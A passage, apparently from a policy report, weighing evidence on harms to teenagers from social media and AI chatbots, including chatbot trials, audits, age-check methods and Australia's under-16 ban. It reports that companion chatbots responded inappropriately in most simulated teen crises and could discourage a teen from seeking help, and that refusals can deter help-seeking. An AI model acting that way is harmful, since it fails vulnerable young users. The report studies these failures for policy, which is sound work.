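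Some careful studies have found no such harm. In *Social Media and Teen Self-Esteem*, Hales reports on 653 teenagers over three years. Girls who started using social media early had higher self-esteem, and early users spent no less time with friends. This study can't establish cause either, since confident girls may join sooner. On balance, heavy use probably makes some teenagers unhappier. The average effect is probably small, but a small average doesn't rule out serious harm to some teenagers.

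### How a small average can hide serious harm

Suppose a survey measures wellbeing on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and that 1,000 teenagers start using a new product. The product might affect them in any of these ways:

| What happens to the 1,000 teenagers | Average change |
|---|---|
| All of them lose half a point | −0.5 points |
| 50 lose 10 points and 950 stay the same | −0.5 points |
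| 50 lose 12 points, 200 gain 3 points and 750 stay the same | 0 |

An average loss of half a point among 1,000 teenagers could mean that everyone lost half a point, which hardly anyone would notice. It could also mean that 50 of them lost 10 points each and the rest didn't change. Ten points is a full standard deviation, enough to take an average teenager down to about the 16th percentile. A study that reports only the average can't distinguish between these cases. If 200 others also gained a little, the average could be zero even though one in twenty was doing much worse. In a country with 20 million teenage users, one in twenty is a million people.

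Even the average effect would be hard to detect, because half a point is only 0.05 standard deviations. A simple trial would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding it. Researchers can look for a badly affected minority directly, by counting how many people get much worse or by measuring the same people many times. They need such evidence to show that this minority exists, because a small average effect is equally consistent with a small effect on everyone.

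### Trials of chatbot use

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or voice and to a type of conversation topic. People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for differences at the start of the study.

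Participants in the trial chose how long to talk to the chatbot, so people whose social lives were getting worse may have used it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Participants were 40 years old on average and used the chatbot for about five minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. The trial is therefore weak evidence about teenagers who talk to a companion chatbot for hours.

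Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested how users are affected by a chatbot acting like a friend, a behavior lawmakers want to regulate. They adjusted a model's internal workings to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. Then they randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The friendlier versions made people 6 points sadder, on a 100-point scale, when conversations ended. At first people rated these versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points.

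People became more attached to a chatbot they were enjoying less, and after a month Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. Attachment peaked with moderately friendly versions, so a rule aimed only at extreme behaviour might miss the versions that people find hardest to give up. This trial is good evidence that a design choice causes attachment, at least in adults over a month, but it doesn't show that the attachment later becomes harmful.

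A smaller trial found less cause for concern. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports on 183 people who either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people, and a month later the word games had proved more habit-forming. With so few participants, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect or serious harm to a few people.

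Researchers have also tested taking chatbots away, as others did with Facebook. Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026). Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also saw people in person more often. The group's emotional state and general wellbeing did not change significantly. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

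Most of these people used ChatGPT mainly to get things done rather than for company. Some said that without it they had asked relatives for recipes or talked over ideas with colleagues. If teenagers respond the same way, a law that covers only companion chatbots would not address this effect. But everyone knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their answers. Also, about 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for the dropouts.

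The follow-up also shows why usage logs matter. People in the two-week group reported using AI much less than the others did, but among participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference was not statistically significant. If the researchers had relied on self-reports alone, they would have been much more confident that the habit had changed.

Experiments have also found benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2026) found that people felt less lonely just after talking to a companion, by about as much as after talking to another person. This is compatible with Kirk's results, because a conversation can make someone feel better for an evening without making them feel better over a month. Relief and dependence can also occur together. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who reported less loneliness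 than other users but more problematic use.

The larger trials enrolled adults, so the results may not apply to 14-year-olds, who could be harmed or helped more.

### Studies of teenagers

Kim and colleagues ran one of the few experiments with younger adolescents. They showed 284 American children aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, two short conversations about a student whose group had ignored her ideas. The chatbot gave similar advice in both, but in one it said it cared and would always be there, and in the other it said AI has no feelings. Of the children who expressed a view, 67% preferred the caring version, compared with 53% of parents, although the children did not rate it as significantly more helpful.

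Children who preferred the caring chatbot had poorer family relationships than those who preferred the plainer one, and scored about 6 points higher for anxiety on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. The children most drawn to a caring chatbot may therefore be the most likely to depend on it. But the children only read transcripts for a few minutes and didn't chat with either version, so the experiment did not measure how using the chatbots affected them.

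*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) analysed 318 Reddit posts about Character.AI by people who gave their age as 13 to 17. Many had started using the app for comfort or creative play. Some then described losing sleep, falling behind at school and returning to the app after trying to quit. Others stopped after making friends offline or because changes to the app annoyed them.

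These posts show what dependence can look like, but not how common it is. The researchers searched for words such as "addict" and "obsess", so contented users were unlikely to appear. A broader study, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), drew on 3,930 posts that software had classified as relevant to teenagers. Users described finding comfort, exploring their identity and rehearsing difficult conversations, as well as becoming dependent and withdrawing from other people. Some felt guilt or grief over a chatbot even though they knew it was artificial.

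Surveys are better suited to measuring how common chatbot use is. The American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) reports that one in five teenagers in the 2025 Common Sense Media survey behind the 72% figure spent at least as much time with AI companions as with friends. This is hard to interpret because the survey defined companions broadly. Common Sense Media was also campaigning for a ban on companions for minors when it released the results, according to its announcement of *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025). That is a reason to check the numbers against other surveys, though it doesn't make them wrong.

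In the largest recent survey, the polling company Gallup and Boston Children's Hospital questioned people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Исследование* (Век, 2026), a Russian newspaper report, gives the sample as 15,925. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most companion users must have had one too. Gallup's landing page for the study, *Boston Children's Hospital*, also names Pinterest, a social media company with a commercial interest in the subject.

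Gallup found that young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who didn't, but its researchers could not tell whether loneliness led people to AI, AI affected their social lives, or something else explained both. A survey that questions each person once can't separate these possibilities, however many people it includes. Online habits may also not be the most important influence. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026) reports that wellbeing was more closely linked to safety at home, family finances and supportive relationships than to online habits. A lonely 16-year-old without a trusted adult might use a companion chatbot heavily and be no happier if a law banned it.

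### Tests by researchers posing as minors

Saha and colleagues cite tests in which researchers posed as teenagers in crises involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or drug use. Companion chatbots responded inappropriately in nearly 80% of these simulated crises and directed the supposed teenager to relevant help in only 10%. Another test examined software designed to detect risky conversations between young people and AI, and even the best system missed about one in three.

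These audits are strong evidence that products were unsafe when tested, and a company can't attribute the results to an unusually troubled user. Researchers can also repeat them after each update without putting a real child at risk. But testers may not write like teenagers, and short tests miss problems that develop over weeks. Somebody also has to decide which replies are bad. Many existing tests count a refusal as safe. For *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 social workers, therapists and others who work with vulnerable young people. They warn that refusing can discourage a teenager who was already reluctant to ask for help.

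An audit's failure rate is also not a rate of harm, which depends on several other numbers:

serious harms = users × share in crisis × share of bad replies × share of bad replies that cause serious harm

Audits measure only how often chatbots reply badly when a teenager mentions a crisis. Companies could estimate the share of users in crisis from their logs, but nobody has a good estimate of how often a bad reply causes harm. The total harm depends heavily on that rate. Suppose a companion app has a million teenage users, 1% of them mention a crisis in a given month, and 80% of those get a bad reply. That is 8,000 teenagers. If one bad reply in 100 leads to serious harm that would not otherwise have happened, the app causes 80 serious harms a month. If one in 10,000 does, it causes fewer than one.

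### What conversation logs add

Individual cases provide stronger evidence about chatbots than they did about social media. A record of a teenager's feed shows what she saw, but usually not what she thought of it. A chatbot log contains both sides of the conversation in order, so an investigator can see whether the teenager or the chatbot first raised suicide, whether she mentioned telling her mother, and how the chatbot replied. If the chatbot discouraged her from telling anyone, the log is direct evidence of a fault in the product, even if nobody can prove what she would have done otherwise.

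Logs still don't show how often chatbots cause harm, because lawsuits bring out the worst conversations. Some users of any popular product will also die by suicide for unrelated reasons. If five million teenagers used a chatbot that had no effect on suicide, about 500 of them would still die by suicide each year, assuming a rate of 10 per 100,000, roughly the American rate for older teenagers. To estimate a chatbot's effect, researchers would need logs from a representative group of users, including those who came to no harm, and a way to estimate what would have happened without the chatbot.

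Very few researchers have obtained such logs from minors. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used 253 conversations donated by 11 Character.AI users aged 13 to 21, with their own and their parents' agreement. Parents who read excerpts tended to treat a single mention of suicide or flirting as high risk, whereas child development experts looked for patterns over time. The isolated excerpts that a complaint usually contains are therefore not enough for the kind of judgement these experts wanted to make.

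### The trial that would settle most

The most useful next study would combine these methods. Researchers would recruit teenagers who already use a chatbot, with their consent and a parent's, and get access to their logs. They would then randomly assign which features each teenager had. One might keep the chatbot's memory but lose its unprompted messages, while another had the reverse. A single trial could test several features this way, as Kirk and colleagues did with friendliness, topic and memory.

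To keep the trial ethical, researchers would only remove or soften features that the teenagers already had, and everyone would keep full crisis safeguards. The trial should last at least a school year, to allow time for effects on friendships to appear. Researchers should decide in advance to count the teenagers who get much worse, as well as comparing averages. If 5% normally deteriorate badly and removing a feature cuts this to 4%, they would need about 6,700 teenagers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is a huge study for a university, but not for a company with millions of users, which can already compare versions of its product to see which people use most.

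Parental consent would be the hardest problem. Cha and colleagues point out that requiring it tends to exclude the young people at highest risk, who may be hiding their use or have parents who wouldn't sign. Researchers could check how much this matters by comparing participants' logs with anonymous statistics on everyone else of the same age. Even a trial of this size would be too small to measure an effect on suicide, so regulators would still have to rely on audits and individual cases to judge crisis safeguards.

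## Whether age checks and age limits keep children out

Any rule that treats minors differently, whether it bars them from a chatbot or only switches off its memory, depends on the company knowing which users are minors. For most of the history of social media, companies just asked users their age. In 2024 many large services still required only a stated age at sign-up, according to eSafety. A nine-year-old who claimed to be 13 to open an account would be listed as 16 when she was 12. Australia's minimum-age law was the first national attempt to improve on this for social media, and its first year is probably the best evidence on whether an age limit for chatbots would work.

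### How companies check a user's age

The strictest common method is a document check, a form of age verification. The user photographs a passport or driving licence, and software reads the date of birth and looks for signs of forgery. It then compares the photo on the document with a new selfie, so that a child can't use a parent's document. The comparison is very accurate when the photos are good. In tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the best programs wrongly reject fewer than 1% of genuine matches.

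A document also reveals a name, a face and often an address. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users from a contractor that handled age appeals. A third party can reduce this exposure by checking the document and sending the platform only a signed message that the user is over 16. But many teenagers have no photo ID.

Age estimation needs only a selfie or a short video. Software first checks that the camera is pointing at a live person. A model trained on faces of known age then produces an estimate, such as 17.4 years, and the company can delete the image immediately. These estimates are rough. When NIST tested six programs in 2024, the best average error on a set of visa photos was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 a decade earlier, and errors were usually larger for women's faces. A 2025 trial for the Australian government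 found that face estimation was 92% accurate for adults but less reliable for people within two or three years of 16. The company that ran the trial earns money by certifying age-check products, so its caution about teenagers is more persuasive than its general optimism.

Companies can allow for these errors by setting the pass mark above the legal age. Suppose a program's errors follow a bell curve and average three years. If the pass mark is 18, about 30% of 16-year-olds will pass as adults. Raising the pass mark to 21 cuts that share to about 9%, but about 70% of 19-year-olds will then fail and need another check.

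Age prediction requires nothing extra from most users. The company collects clues such as the hours when an account is active, the ages of its contacts and messages wishing its owner a happy 14th birthday. A model trained on accounts of known age uses these clues to estimate the probability that the user is a minor. If the probability is above some threshold, the company restricts the account or asks for a face scan or document. No new information leaves the company, but its software must keep analysing users' behaviour. Outsiders can't easily test the model's accuracy, because only the company has the data.

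A device or app store signal moves the age check to the phone. A parent enters a child's birth date when setting up the phone, and the operating system then sends each app the user's age bracket. Under California's AB 1043, from January 2027, the brackets will be under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and adult. The signal gives the app very little other information. But it is only as accurate as the birth date entered at set-up, and it can't show who is using the phone.

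### Why a fairly accurate check flags many adults

Suppose a chatbot has a million users, a tenth of whom are minors. The company's software correctly identifies 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults as minors.

| | Flagged as minors | Treated as adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Adults | 45,000 | 855,000 | 900,000 |
| Total | 135,000 | 865,000 | 1,000,000 |

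A third of the people flagged are adults, even though the software correctly classifies 95% of adults, because adults outnumber minors nine to one. Adults make up more of those flagged on services where minors are a smaller share of users. If only 2% of the million users were minors, the same software would flag 18,000 minors and 49,000 adults, so nearly three in four of those flagged would be adults.

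The company could require stronger evidence that a user is a minor before flagging them, but it would then miss more minors. It could also let flagged users appeal with a face scan or a document. That would help the 45,000 flagged adults, but minors can appeal too. If a tenth of the 90,000 flagged minors passed the second check, the number missed would rise from 10,000 to 19,000.

How much these errors matter depends on what happens to a flagged user. If the law excludes minors, an adult flagged by mistake loses the service until she proves her age, whereas under a law like New York's she can still use the chatbot, but it doesn't flatter her.

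### What happened in Australia

The most detailed results come from eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the first report of a two-year evaluation designed with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. Researchers surveyed children and parents around the time the law took effect in December 2025, and again in March and April 2026. The figures below cover 803 children aged 10 to 15 who answered both times.

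| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Held an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Held a YouTube account | 33.2% | 23.3% |
| Held a TikTok account | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Held a Snapchat account | 28.6% | 23.3% |
| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Thought most children their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |

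Account-holding fell by about a fifth and use by about a twentieth. About seven in ten children who had held an account still had one. Of all the children surveyed, 13% had lost or given up every account, but most of them kept using the platforms without one, which they could do by watching YouTube logged out, for example, or borrowing a sibling's account. About three in five children used social media at least daily, the same share as before, and most reported little or no change in their wellbeing.

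Parents seem to have become less aware of their children's social media use. The share of child users whose parents didn't know they used it rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. Critics of excluding children predicted this kind of secrecy, though some parents may just have assumed that the law had worked.

Children's beliefs about their peers changed in a way that is more encouraging for the law's supporters. Fewer children thought that most others their age used social media, and the share who thought those without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. If these beliefs keep shifting, the change could eventually matter more than the account closures, because a child who thinks everyone else is on TikTok has a strong reason to want it.

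eSafety had no unaffected group for comparison. The children were also a few months older at the second survey, and social media use tends to rise with age, so the figures may slightly understate the law's effect. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, tried to deal with this by comparing teenagers just under 16 with those just over it. They followed 408 adolescents, aged 12 to 16 when the law began, for about three months.

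More than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms. Daily social media use barely changed among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds, and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. The gap between the two older groups widened by 18 percentage points, which could mean that use among 14- and 15-year-olds would have grown without the law. But the oldest group had only about 100 members, and the formal comparison around the age of 16 included only 87 people. The estimated difference in daily use was 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other. That interval is compatible with almost any effect, so the study can't show that the law failed to reduce use.

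Barnes and colleagues also recruited partly through advertisements and mailing lists, and two-thirds of their participants lived in New South Wales, so their 85% is not a national estimate. It is, however, close to eSafety's 81.5%.

Neither study found children moving from social media to chatbots. eSafety found no significant change in how often children used AI chatbots, assistants or companions. In Barnes and colleagues' study, between 23% and 40% of adolescents, depending on age, said they had spent less time with AI companions since the law began, while 8% to 12% said they had spent more. These findings are weak evidence about what a stricter law would do, because most of these children still had social media and so had little reason to replace it.

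Other surveys have found similar results. The Molly Rose Foundation, a charity set up in memory of Molly Russell, polled 1,050 Australian children aged 12 to 15. TechSpot reports that 61% of those who had accounts before the law still had access to at least one. According to Newswav, about 70% of those still using the restricted platforms said doing so was easy.

The latest data come from July 2026, seven months after the law began. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a study in *JAMA Pediatrics* of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15. Of these, 57 had lost an account and 60 had received an age check from at least one platform, but 105 had kept or created an account. Their daily use was similar to that of a group surveyed in February 2024. The study was small and compared different teenagers more than two years apart, but it found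 no sign that the law had become more effective after the first few months.

The companies' own counts of removed accounts look much more impressive, but they are a poor measure of how many children are off social media. Meta removed 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts in the first year, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). The total across all platforms had passed five million by June. Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so many of these must have been second, abandoned or replacement accounts.

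### How children kept their accounts

eSafety asked the children who still held accounts how they had kept them. They could give more than one answer.

| Reason | Share of children with an account |
|---|---|
| The platform had not yet asked for proof of age | 50.2% |
| The account listed an age of 16 or above | 37.1% |
| The platform's check got the child's age wrong | 18.2% |
| The child used another trick, such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% |
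| A parent helped | 10.9% |
| The child opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% |
| The child used a virtual private network (VPN) | 7.4% |
| A parent reported the account but the platform left it open | 4.1% |
| The child appealed successfully | 2.5% |

Most often, children kept their accounts without having to do anything. One parent told the researchers that her daughter's accounts had stayed active even though the girl had signed up with her real date of birth.

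The adolescents in Barnes and colleagues' study described similarly weak checks. Platforms most often just asked users their age, as 24% of those aged 12 and 13 and 39% of those aged 14 and 15 reported. They asked 13% of the younger group and 27% of the older group for a selfie, and only 5% and 11% for a photo of official ID. Younger children were more likely to get in through someone else's account (29%, against 9% of the older group). Between 15% and 19% used a fake account, and 2% to 3% used a VPN or something similar.

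### Whether the idea failed or the platforms didn't apply it

These results may mean that age limits can't work on something teenagers want so much, or that the platforms barely applied this one. AVPA, the trade body for age-check companies, argues for the second explanation in *BMJ publishes research confirming age assurance is not being deployed in Australia* and says that nobody has yet properly tested the law. Its members sell age checks, so it has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but half of the children who kept accounts did say that a platform had never asked about their age. Amrit Kaur Purba made the same distinction in a commentary on the BMJ study, writing that "legislating a restriction is not the same as enforcing one" (quoted in Psychiatric News).

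The Australian government defended its social media ban by comparing it to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). The comparison is reasonable because people don't expect a drinking age to stop every teenager, but a drinking age wouldn't stop many if half the bars never asked anyone's age.

Better checks would still have left two problems. Some children faced a check and passed it because the software misjudged them or they fooled it. The law also applies only to accounts. In the follow-up survey, 81.5% of children used a restricted platform but only 42.1% held an account on one, so nearly half of the users had no account of their own. Even a perfect check at sign-up wouldn't have affected children who watched without logging in.

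Barnes and colleagues add that social media may be too central to teenagers' friendships for an age limit to stop those who already use it. They think the law may do more for children under eight, most of whom have not started using social media, and that its full effects may not be clear for a decade.

On balance, the accounts stayed open mainly because platforms didn't check ages. Use fell only slightly, both for that reason and because the law's scope is limited. It isn't clear how well the law would work if platforms applied it. The government's lawyer told the High Court in November that he could not say whether the fault lay with the technology or with the platforms' failure to use it.

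### Fines and court challenges

eSafety began investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube in March 2026. In June the government announced that it would double the maximum fine and let eSafety demand evidence from the platforms, as well as from age-check companies and app stores, according to AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026). These powers matter because, to prove a breach of the "reasonable steps" duty, eSafety has to show what a company did and could have done.

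The Chinese news site Ifeng reports that by October the maximum fine had risen to A$109.2 million and eSafety could also question current and former employees. Other reports put the fine at A$49.5 million or A$99 million. The law sets the fine in penalty units, and the original maximum of 150,000 units was worth A$49.5 million. Twice that many units would be worth A$99 million at the old rate, so the A$109.2 million figure probably reflects a rise in the value of each unit.

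Anika Wells, the communications minister, said in October that she expected legal action against all five platforms. She said the commissioner was "now using those powers to prepare her case" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Social media ban*). There was no sign of a filing by early December, so after a year no fines had been imposed.

The law also faces two High Court challenges, described in ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026). The Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney rights group, argues that the law violates the freedom of political communication implied in Australia's constitution. Reddit also raises privacy concerns and says it doesn't belong in the same category as the other platforms. The government replied that the burden on speech was "indirect and modest in extent", partly because children can still see some content without an account, according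 to The Express Tribune's *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step, says govt* (2026).

The hearing ended on 4 November and the judges have not yet ruled. The survey results could help either side, because a law that leaves most under-16s on social media doesn't restrict their speech very much but is also harder to justify by its benefits.

### British evidence on stricter checks

Britain is a better test of how age checks work when companies apply them. Since July 2025, pornography sites there have had to use "highly effective" age assurance, and asking users to state their age doesn't qualify. Barnes and colleagues cite estimates that access to these sites then fell by 30% to 50%, far more than social media use fell in Australia. Some of the drop must come from adults who didn't want to prove their age and from people who got around the checks.

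One such way is to use a VPN, which routes a user's connection through another country so that websites treat her as if she were there. Barnes and colleagues report that VPN subscriptions rose by more than 1,000% in some cases after the British checks began, though percentages like this can describe a brief spike at a single provider. Ofcom later estimated that the number of people using VPN apps each day had roughly doubled and then fallen back. Many of these users were presumably adults. Some people also got past Discord's face scan by pointing the camera at a video game character.

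Other users went to sites that ignored the law. Tech Policy Press notes that these sites had large increases in British visitors in the first month. Research found similar shifts after Louisiana and other American states introduced checks like those the Supreme Court later allowed in its Paxton ruling. Some minors may therefore have seen more extreme material than before.

Australia's low VPN use probably doesn't reliably predict what would happen under stricter enforcement, because eSafety suggests that children there seldom needed a workaround. Britain may soon find out what stricter enforcement does, as its government announced its own under-16 limit for social media in June 2026. GMX reports that technology minister Kanishka Narayan said platforms would have to use "highly effective age assurance" rather than take "reasonable steps". A British regulator would then need to show only that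 a company's check didn't work well enough, without having to argue about how hard the company had tried.

### What would be different for chatbots

Chatbot companies have more information for predicting a user's age than social media companies do. A teenager who watches videos may type nothing for weeks, whereas a student worried about a chemistry test might tell a chatbot about the test, his teacher and his parents in one evening. But a father asking for fractions exercises, an adult going back to school or a novelist writing as a 13-year-old might be mistaken for a minor. The most revealing clues will often be in the most private conversations, so better prediction may require more intrusive analysis.

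Public evidence on age prediction in use is only moderately reassuring. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that OpenAI's system had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults, close to the 10% in the example above. A miss rate alone is hard to judge, though, because a company can reduce it by wrongly flagging more adults. On social media, Meta attributes some of its removals to "proactive AI enforcement", according to The Straits Times, but the July survey suggests that most Australian teenagers still had an account somewhere.

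Age prediction also works poorly without an account. Some chatbots, including ChatGPT, have let people chat without logging in, which leaves the software with only the current conversation to judge by. A strict age limit would have to end this kind of use. New York's law deals with it more simply by requiring the restricted version for anyone who hasn't passed an age check.

Teenagers can probably switch services more easily with chatbots than with social media. A teenager who moves to an obscure social network leaves her friends behind, but a companion chatbot works just as well if nobody she knows uses it. She would lose whatever the old chatbot had stored about her, though she could describe the same character to a new one. Many chatbot providers are small and some are abroad, so a regulator that took most of a year to prepare a case against five of the world's best-known platforms would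 struggle to pursue them all. If she runs a free model on a home computer, no company is involved that could check her age.

A limit on companion chatbots should be easier for families to accept in one respect, though. A child who loses social media while her classmates keep it may miss invitations and jokes, which is one reason parents give in. She would miss much less of her classmates' social life without a companion chatbot, and relatively few of them use one. A family can therefore refuse a companion chatbot without waiting for other families to do the same, and an age limit that deterred only casual users would still prevent some children from becoming attached.

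### How COPPA can discourage age checks

Age checks are also difficult for American companies because the checks themselves can collect data that COPPA protects. A photo of a child's face and a scan of her passport both count as personal information, so a company may need a parent's consent to collect either from a child under 13.

COPPA can discourage companies from running the age checks that would identify the children it protects, because its duties for general services depend largely on what the company knows. Suppose a general-purpose chatbot asks every new user for a selfie, and the software correctly estimates that one user is 11. The company now knows that it has collected a child's photo without a parent's consent. It couldn't have asked for consent first, because it didn't know the user was a child until it had the photo. A company that accepts a stated age of 13 and looks no further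 faces less legal risk.

Age prediction has a similar problem. To learn how 11-year-olds write, a model needs examples from children the company knows are 11, and collecting those generally requires their parents' consent. For companies that check age with selfies, deleting the images immediately protects children's privacy and avoids building up a collection of faces that hackers could steal, but it may make it harder to show a regulator that the checks were accurate.

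The FTC, which enforces COPPA, tried to reduce the conflict in February 2026. It said it would not take action against general-audience services that collect data only to determine age, as long as they tell users, keep the data secure, delete it promptly and choose a reasonably accurate method. This enforcement policy helps, but it doesn't change the Act. A later commission could withdraw it, and state attorneys general can also enforce COPPA. The same conflict has come up in New Mexico's case against Meta.

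An age signal from the phone avoids much of the difficulty of checking ages, because a parent supplies the age and the app receives only an age bracket. But a chatbot company that receives an "under 13" signal can no longer claim it didn't know the child's age, so it must either get a parent's consent before collecting her data or turn her away.

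## Whether design rules change products and children's lives

Once a company knows which users are children, a design rule helps them only if it changes the product, the new product changes what they do, and that improves their lives. For example, a law requiring apps to stay silent at night benefits a 14-year-old only if her phone stops buzzing, she stops picking it up, and she sleeps better as a result. Researchers know a fair amount about whether products changed, less about whether behaviour did, and very little about the effects on wellbeing.

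### Product changes after the UK code

*Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (Wood, 2024) counts 128 changes to children's privacy and safety that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced between 2017 and 2024. Forty-two came in 2021, the year the UK's children's code took full effect. About half of the 128 were new defaults, such as private accounts for teenagers. Children and Screens' *UK Age-Appropriate Design Code Impact Assessment* separately documents 91 changes after the code.

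The timing suggests that the code mattered, although Frances Haugen's disclosures came in the same year. Wood also had to rely mainly on what companies announced, because only eight of the 50 he wrote to replied. He had reason to hope the code had worked, because he used to be a deputy commissioner at the regulator that wrote it. So did Beeban Kidron, who persuaded Parliament to require the code and chairs one of the bodies behind his research.

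His follow-up, 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives* (2026), was less encouraging. It covers 108 changes across 70 platforms, including chatbots, between 2024 and 2026. Among the four largest companies, tools that someone has to switch on, usually parental controls, had replaced defaults as the most common change. Posos Devrani (2026), in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, suggests that these companies had already changed their main defaults and turned to measures that are easier to announce than to verify.

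This shift matters because most people leave defaults alone and few parents use optional tools. Instagram said that when it tested private accounts as the default for new teenage users in 2021, eight in ten kept the setting. Snap's chief executive told the US Senate in January 2024 that about 400,000 of the roughly 20 million American teenagers on Snapchat, or 2%, had linked their accounts to its parental tools. The gap is very large, though the figures come from different products and linking accounts takes more effort than leaving a setting alone. LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026) reports little independently audited evidence on how many families use parental tools or whether the tools work.

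It also seems that no independent group has measured whether private accounts reduced unwanted contact from adults. Parents would care about that benefit most, and a count of product changes can't show whether it happened.

### Tests of the safety features

Some of the announced features did not work. For Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), university researchers and Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, tested 47 of the 53 safety features that Meta listed for Instagram. They set up accounts for a teenager, a supervising parent and a stranger trying to reach the teenager, then acted out situations where each feature should have helped. They found that 8 features worked as advertised, 9 were useful but limited, and 30 were ineffective or no longer available.

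One of the discontinued features was "Take a Break", a reminder much like the ones several states now require chatbots to give. A night-time "quiet mode", which silences notifications, did work, according to *Meta's safety features fail teens, child safety groups find*.

The groups behind the report campaign for stricter laws, and Meta called the findings "dangerously speculative", according to the San Antonio Observer. The 64% failure rate weights every feature equally, so a broken filter for rude comments counts as much as a broken block on messages from strangers. But anyone with a few test accounts can repeat the tests, which makes them easier to check than Meta's assurances.

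A second audit found a similar failure rate on four platforms. Between December 2025 and June 2026, researchers at New York University and Northeastern University tested Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube with support from the nonprofit Heat Initiative, according to i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?*. Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing* counts 51 of 86 features as failures, including some that worked but that a child could not realistically find in the settings. Adults could find and message teenagers on Snapchat without restriction. After a teenage account searched for eating disorder content on TikTok, the platform suggested searching for "how to pretend to eat your food".

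### Time limits and reminders

TikTok introduced a default prompt that appears after a teenager has used the app for 60 minutes in a day. In the company's test, average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or by 1.4%, according to internal documents from a lawsuit by Kentucky described in ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. The state alleges that TikTok judged the tool partly by whether it was "improving public trust" through media coverage, and that it planned to reconsider the design if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) reports that the company did not revisit the issue after the test. TikTok said the complaint quoted its documents selectively and out of context.

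The prompt probably failed because teenagers could dismiss it. A 13-year-old in a British government study said they obeyed a similar limit for a few days, then pressed "ignore" every time it appeared.

That study, DSIT's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), tested stricter limits with 309 families with children aged 13 to 17 during May 2026. Some families limited each of six apps to 15 minutes a day, some blocked the apps from 9pm to 7am, some deleted them, and a comparison group changed nothing.

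Families found the 15-minute limit hardest to keep. It cut teenagers off in the middle of conversations and led to constant requests for extensions, although some became more deliberate about how they used their time. The curfew was easiest to enforce and had the most consistent reported benefits for sleep, but many teenagers just used the apps earlier in the evening. Deleting the apps reduced social media use most, but it also isolated teenagers most from their friends. In all three groups, some teenagers switched to other devices or messaging services.

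These results are only suggestive, because families described their own experiences, partly chose which limit to try, and sometimes switched to another. Still, the curfew's relative success makes sense, because it applies when most teenagers need to stop anyway. The UK government has since announced default protections for 16- and 17-year-olds against endless scrolling and overnight use. A New Mexico judge ordered Meta in August 2026 to introduce time limits for minors in that state, according to Education Week.

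### Notifications and hidden likes

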